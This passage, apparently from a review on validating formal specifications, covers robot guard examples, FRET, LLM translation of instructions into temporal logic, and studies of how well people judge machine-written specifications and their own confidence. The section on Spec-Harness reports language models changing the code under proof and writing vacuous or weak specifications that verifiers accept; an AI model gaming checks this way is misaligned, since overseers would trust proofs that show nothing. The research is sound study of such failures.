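On A's guard clause, the detour scores 0, and so does a run in which the robot waits 15 steps and then walks straight along the row. In that second run, the robot is two moves from the guard at step 20 and directly beneath him at step 21. The second run would expose the fault to the owner, but a tool that shows her only the detour will reassure her. The original waiting plan, which starts one step later, scores +1, so the tool may not show it. The score measures the robot's distance from the guard, while the fault in A concerns timing.

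Mutating the numbers in the formula deals with time as well. The tool changes one number by one, and the solver looks for a run that satisfies only one of the two versions. Specification A contains the numbers 30, 20 and 2, apart from the zeros at the start of each window. Moving the deadline to 31 has no effect because the game stops at step 30. The other five changes produce questions such as these:

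| Change to A | A run that only one version allows | Does A allow it? | Would the owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline 30 becomes 29 | wait 16 steps, take the detour, arrive at step 30 | yes | yes |
| Guard window ends at 19 instead of 20 | wait 14 steps, walk straight, pass beneath the guard at step 20 | no | no |
| Guard window ends at 21 instead of 20 | wait 15 steps, walk straight, pass beneath the guard at step 21 | yes | no |
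| Distance 2 becomes 1 | walk straight at once | no | no |
| Distance 2 becomes 3 | take the detour one row down | yes | yes |

The third row exposes the fault. Any run that distinguishes A from this version must have the robot within one move of the guard at step 21, so the owner will see a capture whichever run the solver picks, without having to read the formula or search through the plans it allows.

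The method produces more questions as the specification gets longer, and reviewers get tired. It would not have helped if A had contained no guard clause, because there would have been no number to change. The owner can also judge only what the tool draws, so if the model leaves out a wet floor or a second guard, the runs will look safe.

Comparing two candidate formulas works in the same way, except that the candidates come from elsewhere, such as two engineers who have each formalised the same requirement. If one writes A and the other B, every run that A allows and B forbids is a capture. But if the alternative to A is a version with a deadline of 28, both formulas allow the waiting plan, which arrives at step 28. They disagree only on runs that first arrive at step 29 or 30. Whatever the owner says about those runs, she ends up with an unsound formula.

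Candidate specifications can also come from examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys programs that look for the smallest LTL formula that accepts every desired run in a set and rejects every undesired one. Given only desired runs, the smallest such formula is "true", which allows everything, so undesired examples are essential. Neider and Roy note that collecting them can be dangerous in fields such as self-driving cars and medical devices. Even if the owner supplies the detour as a desired run and the straight walk as an undesired one, a program could return "the robot eventually leaves the row", which fits both examples but does not mention the guard.

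The best evidence that people can answer questions of this kind is the experiment by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in which novices arrived at LTL formulas by judging single traces. The novices' candidate formulas always included the right one, but those of a real robot's owner may not. The experiment also used sentences about abstract events, so it does not show how well people would judge a physical robot's runs.

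### Writing requirements in restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is designed to prevent errors while requirements are being written. The user fills in the fields of a structured sentence, such as the condition, component, timing and required response, and FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic. Someone who writes "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped" cannot accidentally omit the "always" operator, because FRET adds the temporal operators. FRET can also simulate a requirement and check whether a set of requirements is realizable.

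Engineers have used FRET for aircraft, medical devices and mobile robots. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it for a robot that helps people to dress. They started with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which team member Hazel Taylor and colleagues had earlier derived from a hazard analysis. The team merged requirements that expressed the same behaviour and split those that contained several obligations, which produced 117 distinct formal requirements.

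A FRET expert checked whether each formalisation was correct, and an expert on robot-assisted dressing checked whether it matched the intended behaviour, so the person who knew the intent had help with the notation. The work took ten weeks. This included about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert, or roughly four minutes per original requirement.

Some of the expert's decisions set the level of safety. In one requirement, the robot had to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". The team turned this into a probability of at least 0.9, based on the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten can satisfy that requirement. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. People writing requirements in FRET have to choose such numbers, which they can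 avoid doing in ordinary English, but FRET cannot determine which numbers are acceptable.

The names in the sentence can also be ambiguous. The tracking requirement was originally that the robot must *detect* the loss of tracking and then stop. In the formal version, "loss_of_user_tracking" could mean that the robot has lost the user or that its software has noticed the loss. Under the second reading, a robot that never notices the loss satisfies the requirement even if it keeps moving. Engineers have to choose between these meanings when they connect the name to a real signal, as the designers of the valve indicator at Three Mile Island had to.

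Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how many ambiguities they found or how often the discussions changed a formula. The project shows that a small team can formalise a realistic set of requirements for a robot that touches people, but it provides no error rate to compare with those from the Lincoln Laboratory experiments. If FRET were applied to specification A, its guard clause would read roughly "Robot shall for 20 ticks satisfy distance_to_guard >= 2". That sentence is clear, but a reviewer would still have to ask what happens at tick 21.

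## Specifications written by language models and checked by people

The dressing-robot team spent ten weeks turning 146 English requirements into formal ones. A language model can propose a formula in about a second, so many projects now have a model write the formulas and a person approve them. That approval is then the only time anyone compares the formulas with what people want.

### From an instruction to a controller

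In robotics, the process starts with an instruction such as "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*). A language model translates it into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. Planning software then computes a controller under which every trajectory of the modelled robot satisfies the formula. Before the robot moves, the user or an engineer acting for her should check that the formula expresses what she intended.

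Software developers do something similar. A programmer describes a function in English, a language model writes a few lines stating what must be true of the function's output, and the programmer reviews those lines instead of the whole program.

Some systems make the check easier to carry out. LIMP, a program that Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes, turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and exposes this interpretation for inspection. Other systems drop the check. Schön and colleagues set out to build a translator that never asks the user for clarification, for robots that have to translate commands on the spot. They compared it with two of the strongest general models on three sets of instructions, and counted a translation as right if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula:

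| Instructions | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | The team's small translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even on the rover's commands, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of 599 wrong. The rover's tasks include setting off explosives and leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds. Some of the mismatches may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, but a syntax check would catch few of the real mistakes. The small translator can only produce well-formed formulas, yet a fifth of its formulas for the robot errands were wrong.

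### A translator with a statistical guarantee

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, tried to cap their translator's error rate using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of options just large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

Take the instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage". The team's formula for it is F(p_red_box ∧ F(storage ∧ pd)). Here p_red_box means that the robot picks up the red box, storage that it is in the storage area, and pd that it puts down whatever it is carrying. The translator builds the formula one symbol at a time:

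1. It gives a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) the instruction and the formula so far, and asks for the next symbol. It repeats the question, normally ten times.
2. It discards answers that break the naming rules and merges synonyms. In the team's illustration, five queries return p_red_box twice, p_red_package once, p_green_bottle once and one garbled answer. Once the garbled answer is gone and the package counts as the box, p_red_box has 75% of the answers and p_green_bottle 25%.
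3. It keeps every symbol whose share reaches a threshold. If one symbol is left, it adds that symbol to the formula and moves on.
4. If several are left, it puts the same question to a second model (DeepSeek v3) and keeps only the symbols that both models support.
5. If there are still several, the user picks one. She can also stop the translation if the right symbol is missing.

The threshold comes from 200 practice instructions whose correct formulas the team already knew. For each one, the program finds the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. It then sorts these 200 numbers from highest to lowest and, for a target of 95%, takes the 191st as the threshold, because 0.95 × 201 rounds up to 191. In at least 191 of the 200 instructions, both models therefore gave every correct symbol a share no lower than the threshold.

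With this threshold, Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the final formula is equivalent to the instruction with a probability of at least 95%, or whatever other target the user sets. They tested three targets, each with ten rounds of 20 new instructions:

| Target | Correct formulas | Instructions on which the program asked the user | The same without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
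| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

With so few tests, one mistake moves a success rate by about half a percentage point, so the 94.4% doesn't contradict the theorem.

At the 95% target, the program never requested help from the user, although roughly one formula in twenty was wrong. It requests help only when more than one symbol passes the threshold. If only one symbol passes and it is wrong, the program adds it to the formula, and the planner cannot detect the error.

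The guarantee is also an average over instructions. Of the 1,000 instructions in the team's dataset, 195 are "hard", meaning their formulas need more than four basic statements. If every error fell on those, about a quarter of them could be mistranslated while overall accuracy stayed at 95%. The guarantee also holds only for instructions drawn from the same source as the practice set, so a warehouse that calibrates the translator on delivery errands has no guarantee for emergency commands.

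The proof also assumes that the user picks the correct symbol whenever it is among the options. Choosing between F and U in a half-built formula requires understanding LTL, and surveys by Greenman and colleagues show that even researchers misread "until". At the 99% target, the program referred 4% of instructions to her. If she chose wrongly on half of those, the error rate would rise from about 1% to about 3%. A tool could instead show her two runs of the robot that distinguish the options. Novices tested by Prasad and colleagues could often judge such runs without knowing any logic.

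People also decide which formula counts as correct. One instruction in the dataset tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass. This could mean that the delivery may happen at any time, or that it starts only after the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and count the second as an error. They acknowledge that the translator may perform worse if the person who labels the practice set reads such sentences differently from the person who later uses the robot.

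Even the formula for the red box has a gap, because the symbol pd doesn't record which object the robot puts down. A robot would satisfy the formula if it picked up the red box, left it in the corridor, fetched a bottle and put the bottle down in storage. A planner that minimises travel would be unlikely to choose this plan, but the formula allows it and is therefore unsound by the definition used for specification A. One repair is F(p_red_box ∧ (¬pd U (storage ∧ pd))), which forbids the robot from putting anything down between picking up the box and reaching storage. The statistical guarantee cannot reveal the gap, because the team's own formula is the standard of correctness.

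### Specifications that verify and say too little

Larger counts of this kind of fault come from software. In the Java Modeling Language, a specification has a *precondition*, which states what inputs the code accepts, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the result. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets both.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a postcondition saying that if the input is a lower-case letter, the result is some capital letter. The verifier accepted it, but this postcondition would also allow a function that turned every lower-case letter into Q, and it does not restrict the result for capital letters. The precondition, by contrast, is too strict, because it rejects characters such as "+" that the function handles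 correctly.

The team collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models wrote nearly all of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of all the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were the original code with no specification added. In 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the proof was about a different program. The two groups overlap, and together they make up 25.7% of the accepted specifications.

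Misu and colleagues tested each specification against five known input-output pairs and against altered outputs, such as the correct number plus one. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both allowed at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, at 94% on one of the two benchmarks. But in nine out of ten of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so the proof held vacuously.

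The 35.6% figure is approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications by hand, and their verdict matched the automatic one for 67. Most of the models were also old, including GPT-4o and open models from the same period, but the problem persists in a newer one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, produced an accepted specification for 88% of the tasks on one benchmark and 74% on the other, but the specifications were adequate by the same test for only 60% and 25% of the tasks. When the agent could see its scores while it worked, the adequate shares rose to 75% and 41%, so automatic feedback fixes some of the inadequate specifications before a person has to check them.

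### Specifications that copy a program's mistakes

The models in that study saw the code without any description of its purpose, so they could only describe what it did. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. They gave three models each program along with its problem statement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification.

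A good specification describes what the problem asked for, so a wrong program must fail verification against it. Each model wrote such specifications for about a quarter of the wrong programs. That is probably an underestimate, particularly for GPT-5.5, because the team sorted the specifications by running them on test cases and could not classify 303 of that model's 727 well-formed specifications this way. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method found only 7. The team also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

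Most of the unfaithful specifications were malformed or failed verification for some other reason, so the user can at least see that something is wrong. The dangerous cases are the 185 wrong programs that passed verification, out of 2,709 attempts across the three models. In 111 of these, the specification matched the program's faulty behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. These passes were most common among the simplest programs. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 29 of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops passed, probably because the verifier can complete a proof about a simple program even when the specification is bad.

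In one of the team's examples, the problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and the program correctly returns 2n(n−1)+1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this expression into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When the model also saw the problem statement, it wrote a definition that built up the diamond layer by layer, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the expression. The copied specification was easier to prove, but the verifier would have accepted it just as easily if the expression had been wrong.

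The published counts also show how much a successful proof is worth. Suppose that half of the programs somebody submits are right:

| Model | Right programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Chance that a program that passed is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

On a subset of the programs, Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language and judges it without a proof. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones, so by the same arithmetic a program it accepts has a 93% chance of being correct. The team's own comparison makes the formal method look much worse than this, because it appears to count an incorrect program as accepted whenever its specification was unfaithful, even if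 the proof failed. HoarePrompt still does better after a correction for this, so a proof against a machine-written specification was weaker evidence of correctness than an informal review by the same model.

A language model may copy a controller's mistakes when an engineer asks it to write a specification for an existing controller, or lets it write both. This risk does not arise when a robot's planner works from a formula, because there is no earlier program for the model to copy.

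### Programmers as reviewers

Kaufman and colleagues tested how well people check specifications written by language models. They took 26 short Python functions from a public set of coding problems. For each function, they chose one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for earlier research, excluding trivial or very long ones.

Each assertion came in five versions, one without a comment and four with an English comment of varying quality, for a total of 260 items. Each of the 86 programmers judged ten items. They saw the function, a description of its purpose and the assertion, and could assume that the function was correct.

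One function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that if the function returns "true", the list contains two unequal numbers within the threshold. For the list [2, 2], "true" is correct, but the assertion raises an error because it skips pairs of equal numbers. It also checks nothing when the function returns "false", so a function that always returned "false" would pass. Only 17.6% of the programmers who judged a wrong assertion for this function rejected it, while 76.9% of those who judged a correct one accepted it.

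Across all the functions, the odds of a correct judgement were almost three times as high for a right assertion (73.9% judged correctly) as for a wrong one (49.0%). This lean towards approving assertions reversed for a function that matches brackets, where 82.4% of people caught the wrong assertion and only 18.2% accepted the right one. Correct judgements took longer than mistaken ones only when the assertion was wrong. For right assertions, the two took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds).

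Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI proposes, or that disproving a false statement may take more mental effort than confirming a true one. A similar affirmation bias appeared in the 2023 robot game, which involved no AI-written code, so trust in AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The programmers rated correct assertions as slightly more complete than incorrect ones, and tended to give higher ratings to assertions that catch more bugs. But the rank correlation between rating and bugs caught was 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation in rank, so a reviewer's impression that an assertion is thorough is weak evidence that it is.

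### Explanations in plain language

One possible remedy is to have the model explain its formula in English. Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this would help. Their four kinds of comment were exact, incomplete (omitting a condition in the assertion), overstated (adding a condition not in the assertion), and both incomplete and overstated.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People took longer when there was a comment to read, about 115 seconds with an exact comment compared with 94 seconds with none. They were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, though the team treats this difference as anecdotal. Incomplete comments also made people more confident.

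For a robot, an overstated comment may be more worrying than an incomplete one. Suppose a model explains specification A as "reach the goal within 30 steps and stay at least two moves from the guard". The second rule ends at step 20, so the comment describes a stronger guarantee than the formula provides, and a reader who trusts it will approve A. Kaufman and colleagues reported a significant loss of accuracy only for incomplete comments. But their experiment paired overstated comments with both right and wrong assertions, and did not test a case in which the comment describes the intent perfectly and hides the one flaw in the formula.

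### Five ways of checking

The ten programmers who thought aloud for the team all saw exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases they read the English first and then used the code to confirm what they had understood. The team identified five strategies, and people often combined several. Specification A shows what each would reveal in the guard example:

| Strategy | What the reviewer does | What it would show about specification A |
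|---|---|---|
| Clause comparison | matches each part of the assertion with the description | nothing, because there is a clause for the goal and one for the guard |
| Logic walk-through | follows the logic from start to finish | the flaw, if she follows the clock past step 20 |
| Positive example | tries a case that should pass | nothing, because the detour passes |
| Negative example | looks for a case where the assertion gives the wrong verdict | the flaw, if she thinks of the waiting plan |
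| Intuition | decides that it looks right or wrong | probably nothing |

Clause comparison worked well when an assertion was missing an entire condition. One participant noticed at once that an assertion about whole numbers never required the numbers to be whole. Every participant used this strategy on four of the five assertions that at least 75% of programmers had judged correctly in the main experiment. The strategy suits faults within a single clause, but the fault in A is in the relation between two clauses.

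People used intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven of those, compared with four errors in the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the errors, since people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard.

In an exploratory analysis of the main experiment, programmers did better on assertions that checked a value's type or stated an equation, and tended to do worse on assertions containing "if ... then", though the second result was borderline (p = 0.05). If the second result is real, it matters for robots, because requirements such as "whenever a stop signal comes, halt" take this form.

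### What carries over to robots

The programmers checked assertions about single Python functions, not temporal logic formulas, and did not have to imagine a robot moving through time. The models that wrote the assertions are now several generations old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes and perhaps different ones. The programmers' accuracy is therefore not a reliable estimate of an engineer's accuracy when approving a robot's specification.

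The difficulty of the human task probably does carry over, because whichever model wrote the text, the reviewer still has to decide whether a general statement fits an intent, and one overlooked case is enough to make her wrong. The programmers had it easier than a robot's owner in one respect, since they could compare the assertion with a written description and a working program. An owner may have only a short instruction and her own idea of what it means.

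Suppose a model translates 1,000 instructions with 91% accuracy, the rate Claude Opus 5.5 achieved on the robot errands, and reviewers perform as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study did. By a rough calculation, the reviewers would approve about 672 of the 910 correct formulas and 46 of the 90 wrong ones. The share of wrong formulas would fall from 9% before review to 6.4% among those approved, but the reviewers would also send back about 238 correct formulas. Reviewers might do better with familiar subject matter or a better tool, and worse if a stronger model made subtler mistakes.

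### What user ratings measure

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence about how people receive machine-written specifications. It uses a language model to write specifications for C programs and strengthens them by checking whether they distinguish a program from altered versions of it. Seventeen graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated 70 pairs of code and specification from 1 to 5 without knowing which specifications people had written.

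| Source of the specifications | Helps the reader understand the program | Captures the program's intended function |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| SpecGen (an earlier tool) | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Preguss (an earlier tool) | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec (an earlier tool) | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Ratings for the first three sources did not differ significantly, so trained readers found the best machine-written specifications about as clear and apt as human ones. The ratings also separated good tools from poor ones. These results support the claim that a formal specification can help people understand a program, a use that the Lincoln Laboratory experiments did not measure.

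But nobody asked the students to find an error, so a high rating doesn't show that they would have noticed one. The students also rated SpecSyn and SpecGen about equally, although the verifier detected a difference between them. In the team's main tests with GPT-5, SpecSyn's specifications covered 76% of the content of the human-written ones, and SpecGen's covered 60%. About 3% of SpecSyn's statements failed the correctness check, compared with 17% of SpecGen's. The tests used 50 programs and the ratings only 14 functions, so the gap may have been smaller in the sample that the students saw.

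SpecSyn's other results suggest a way to give reviewers less to approve. To prove that a large program has a target property, a verifier needs many supporting statements about the program's parts. SpecSyn wrote enough of these to prove 1,022 of 1,421 targets that came from documentation, test suites or earlier research. The verifier checks the supporting statements, and the proof fails if they are too weak. A person has to read the target and the preconditions of the outermost function, because, as with Houdini, an impossible precondition makes any target provable.

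## How far confidence tracks correctness

In both Lincoln Laboratory experiments and in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with Python programmers, people rated their confidence after each verdict. Their ratings were almost the same for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Reviewers' confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which specifications a team should recheck when it cannot recheck them all.

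### Calibration and its parts

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if her average forecast, say a 60% chance of rain, matches how often it rains in the long run.

Confidence can fail in two ways. A person may be too confident overall, which psychologists call *bias*. She may also be unable to tell her right answers from her wrong ones, in which case she lacks *sensitivity*. Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 specifications, get 65 right, and state after each verdict how likely it is to be right:

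| Reviewer | Stated probability | Verdicts that were right | C | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65% every time | 65 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 |
| Beth | 80% every time | 65 of 100 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Carla | 95% on 50 verdicts, 80% on the other 50 | 42 of the first 50, 23 of the other 50 | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.255 |

The Brier score is the average of (f − c)², where f is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who wants a low score does best by stating the probability she really believes. Fleming and Lau show how the score splits into parts:

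Brier score = O + C − R

- O is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. It is 0.65 × 0.35 for all three reviewers.
- C, for calibration, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of verdicts that were right at that probability.
- R, for resolution, is the average squared gap between the share right at each stated probability and the share right overall.

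Carla has the worst score and is the most overconfident, but only her ratings help in deciding what to recheck. Her 50 less confident verdicts contain 27 of her 35 errors. Rechecking 50 of Anna's or Beth's verdicts at random would find 17 or 18 errors. This is why it helps to report bias and sensitivity separately.

### What a five-point scale can show

Participants in the three experiments did not state their confidence as a probability. In 2023 they chose one of five points from "very unconfident" to "very confident", and the programmers in 2026 used a scale from 0 to 5. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, but a stated probability of 0.7 can be checked against how often the person is right when giving it. People also use such scales differently. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that some people are nearly always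 fairly confident and others seldom are.

Siu and colleagues call their participants overconfident. That is fair if "very confident" means expecting to be right much more than 45% of the time, but the scale cannot measure how much they overestimated their accuracy.

Sensitivity is easier to assess, because it only requires a person to give higher ratings when she is right, whatever she means by a rating of 4. One good measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that the ratings are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The three experiments made a simpler comparison between the average ratings for right and wrong answers.

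Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. One was the difference between average confidence on correct and incorrect answers. When he deliberately corrupted a few ratings, every measure fell, as it should. But many of the measures also depended strongly on how well people did the task. Fleming and Lau explain why with the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer and cannot tell which are right, because the right answers are right only by chance.

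The people who judged robot specifications did little better than guessing, but the difficulty of the task probably doesn't fully explain why their confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. The standard statistical model of a two-way choice attributes errors to noisy evidence. By a rough calculation under that model, someone who is right 65% of the time and bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her choice would still be more confident when right than when wrong, by a little under half a standard deviation.

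These experiments also collected only 30 or 10 ratings per person, and Rahnev found that his measures were noisy even with 50. The results therefore describe groups and cannot show which individuals know when they are wrong.

### The confidence ratings side by side

| | Robot game, 2023 | Drawing experiment, 2024 | Python assertions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right compared with wrong | slightly higher (d = 0.09) | no significant difference in any group | no significant difference |
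| What went with higher confidence | familiarity with formal methods | experience of science and engineering | an incomplete English comment |

In 2023 the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny. If the team calculated d in the usual way, against the spread between people, then for both figures to hold, participants' average confidence when right and their average when wrong must have had a correlation of about 0.97. Participants differed a good deal in how confident they generally were, but each person's confidence changed very little between right and wrong answers. A high rating therefore mostly showed that the person was generally confident.

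Among the 49 people less familiar with formal methods, confidence differed slightly between right and wrong answers (d = 0.123). The 13 familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, and the team detected no difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers. Hurley and colleagues later summarised this as expertise separating confidence from accuracy, but 13 people are too few to establish that, since a test on so small a group would probably miss a difference as slight as the one among the other 49. There is firmer evidence that the 13 were much more confident than the rest and only somewhat more accurate.

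Hurley and colleagues predicted that drawing example runs would bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but they measured no such improvement. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.70), and no group's confidence differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

The 2024 test compared the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, so it could not cancel out each person's habits. On the 2023 data, the same kind of test would have given a p-value of about 0.6 and missed the difference. The group that drew runs without a monitor came closest to significance, with p = 0.040 against a corrected threshold of 0.016, and the team considers the method promising. With three groups, though, at least one p-value below 0.05 would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

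In a 2024 study, people with more experience of science and engineering were more confident both when they were right (a correlation of 0.32) and when they were wrong (0.53). The team says that better performance justified their confidence, but its tests found no significant link between this experience and accuracy. Either the correlation of 0.53 or its published p-value of 0.003 may also be wrong, because together they imply about 29 people and the analysis included more than 40.

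The clearest result comes from the 2026 study of programmers, in which Kaufman and colleagues grouped confidence ratings by whether the assertion was correct and whether the programmer judged it correctly. The four group averages all lay between 3.98 and 4.14. The statistical model accounted for each person's habits and each item's difficulty, so the weakness of the 2024 test does not apply here. Programmers who read an incomplete comment averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for those with no comment. That gap of 0.26 is wider than the range of the four averages, so an incomplete comment affected confidence more than being right did.

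### What an approval is worth

If confidence carries no information, a firm approval is worth no more than a hesitant one. What any approval is worth depends on how often reviewers accept right specifications and how often they accept wrong ones. The programmers accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones. Suppose reviewers with the same rates receive 1,000 specifications, of which 800 are right:

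| Outcome | Right specifications | Wrong specifications | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One reviewer approves | 591 | 102 | 85% |
| One reviewer rejects | 209 | 98 | 68% |
| Two independent reviewers both approve | 437 | 52 | 89% |

Each approval multiplies the odds that a specification is correct by 0.739/0.510, or about 1.45. The odds go from 4 to 1 before review to 5.8 to 1 after one approval and 8.4 to 1 after two. It would take nine independent approvals in a row to raise the probability above 99%, and only 53 of the 800 correct specifications would receive all nine.

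A rejection is also weak evidence that a specification is wrong, because only 32% of rejected specifications are. But that is about twice the rate among approved ones (15%), so a team with limited time should recheck the rejected ones first.

These rates come from short Python functions, and half of the assertions were wrong. People searching images for a target tend to miss a larger share when targets are rare, so reviewers who seldom see a wrong specification may catch a smaller share of the wrong ones than the programmers did.

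### Reviewers who miss the same flaw

The figure of 89% assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that once the first has missed a flaw, the second is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Kaufman and colleagues' results for single functions suggest otherwise. They published acceptance rates for the three functions with the widest gap between people's accuracy on the correct and incorrect assertion, and the two with the narrowest. The last column starts from the same 80%:

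| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion | Chance that an approved assertion is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements two lists share | 92% | 90% | 80% |
| Checks for two numbers closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Matches brackets | 18% | 18% | 81% |
| Picks a number from a range | 61% | 40% | 86% |
| Checks a condition on whole numbers | 82% | 25% | 93% |

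For the top three functions, a reviewer's approval is little or no evidence that an assertion is correct. Each percentage seems to rest on only 10 to 20 people, so the rows are rough, but the variation between them is too great to ignore. If 90% of reviewers accept a particular wrong assertion, two independent reviewers will both accept it 81% of the time, compared with 26% at the average acceptance rate of 51%.

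If two reviewers always made the same mistakes, a second approval would leave the chance at 85%. For real pairs of reviewers, it is probably between 85% and 89%.

Experts can also share a mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". A test against altered outputs, like the one Misu and colleagues used on Java specifications, showed that it was incomplete. The corrected version uses "if and only if", which covers both the cases where a condition holds and those where it doesn't. A plain "if" leaves one of these unspecified, as the assertion about close numbers did when the function returned "false".

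Two engineers checking a robot's specification may make the same mistake because they read "if" the same way, have the same map with the second guard missing, or read the same machine-written explanation. If both begin with the safe detour, both are likely to approve specification A. A team could ask one of them to judge the formula and the other to search for a run that ends in capture, which should make their errors less alike. None of the three experiments tested this.

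### Why confidence stays high

Quick acceptance could explain much of the pattern. The programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion spent less time on it than those who caught the error, and people who stop early have seen nothing to make them doubt their answer. One programmer who relied on intuition acknowledged possibly missing a detail, then told the team, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

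This also suggests why the usual link between confidence and accuracy is so weak here. When people judge a faint sound, their errors tend to come from weak evidence, so they feel less sure when they are wrong. But a reviewer who has found three safe detours under specification A has what seems like strong evidence that A is sound, and she is wrong because she hasn't thought of an unsafe plan that A allows. The response times fit this account but don't prove it, because people may also take longer over an assertion that already looks odd to them.

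Fluent text is a less convincing cause. If readable English alone raised confidence, exact comments should have raised it too, but Kaufman and colleagues report a significant rise only for incomplete ones. An incomplete comment may make the assertion seem simpler than it is. In 2023, participants reported afterwards being slightly more confident with English text than with decision trees (d = 0.22), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

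Siu and colleagues suggest that formal methods experts have practised the "construction of rules", but that practice in the "breaking of rules" might be more useful for checking them. An expert who reads the notation easily could take that ease as a sign that she understands the consequences. But participants rated their own familiarity and confidence, and anyone who favours the top of a scale will tend to score high on both. The team's corrections to the familiarity ratings only partly fix this problem.

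### Whether feedback or training would help

In other tasks, feedback has changed people's overall confidence more easily than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested 518 people across two experiments on a visual task, and told about half of them after each answer whether they were right. The feedback reduced bias but did not change sensitivity, both in the task and in the confidence ratings.

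Bornstein and Zickafoose told people how overconfident they were about general knowledge and eyewitness memory. Their confidence fell, but their calibration and resolution did not improve. Lower confidence alone wouldn't help a team choose which verdicts to recheck, though it might make a reviewer search longer.

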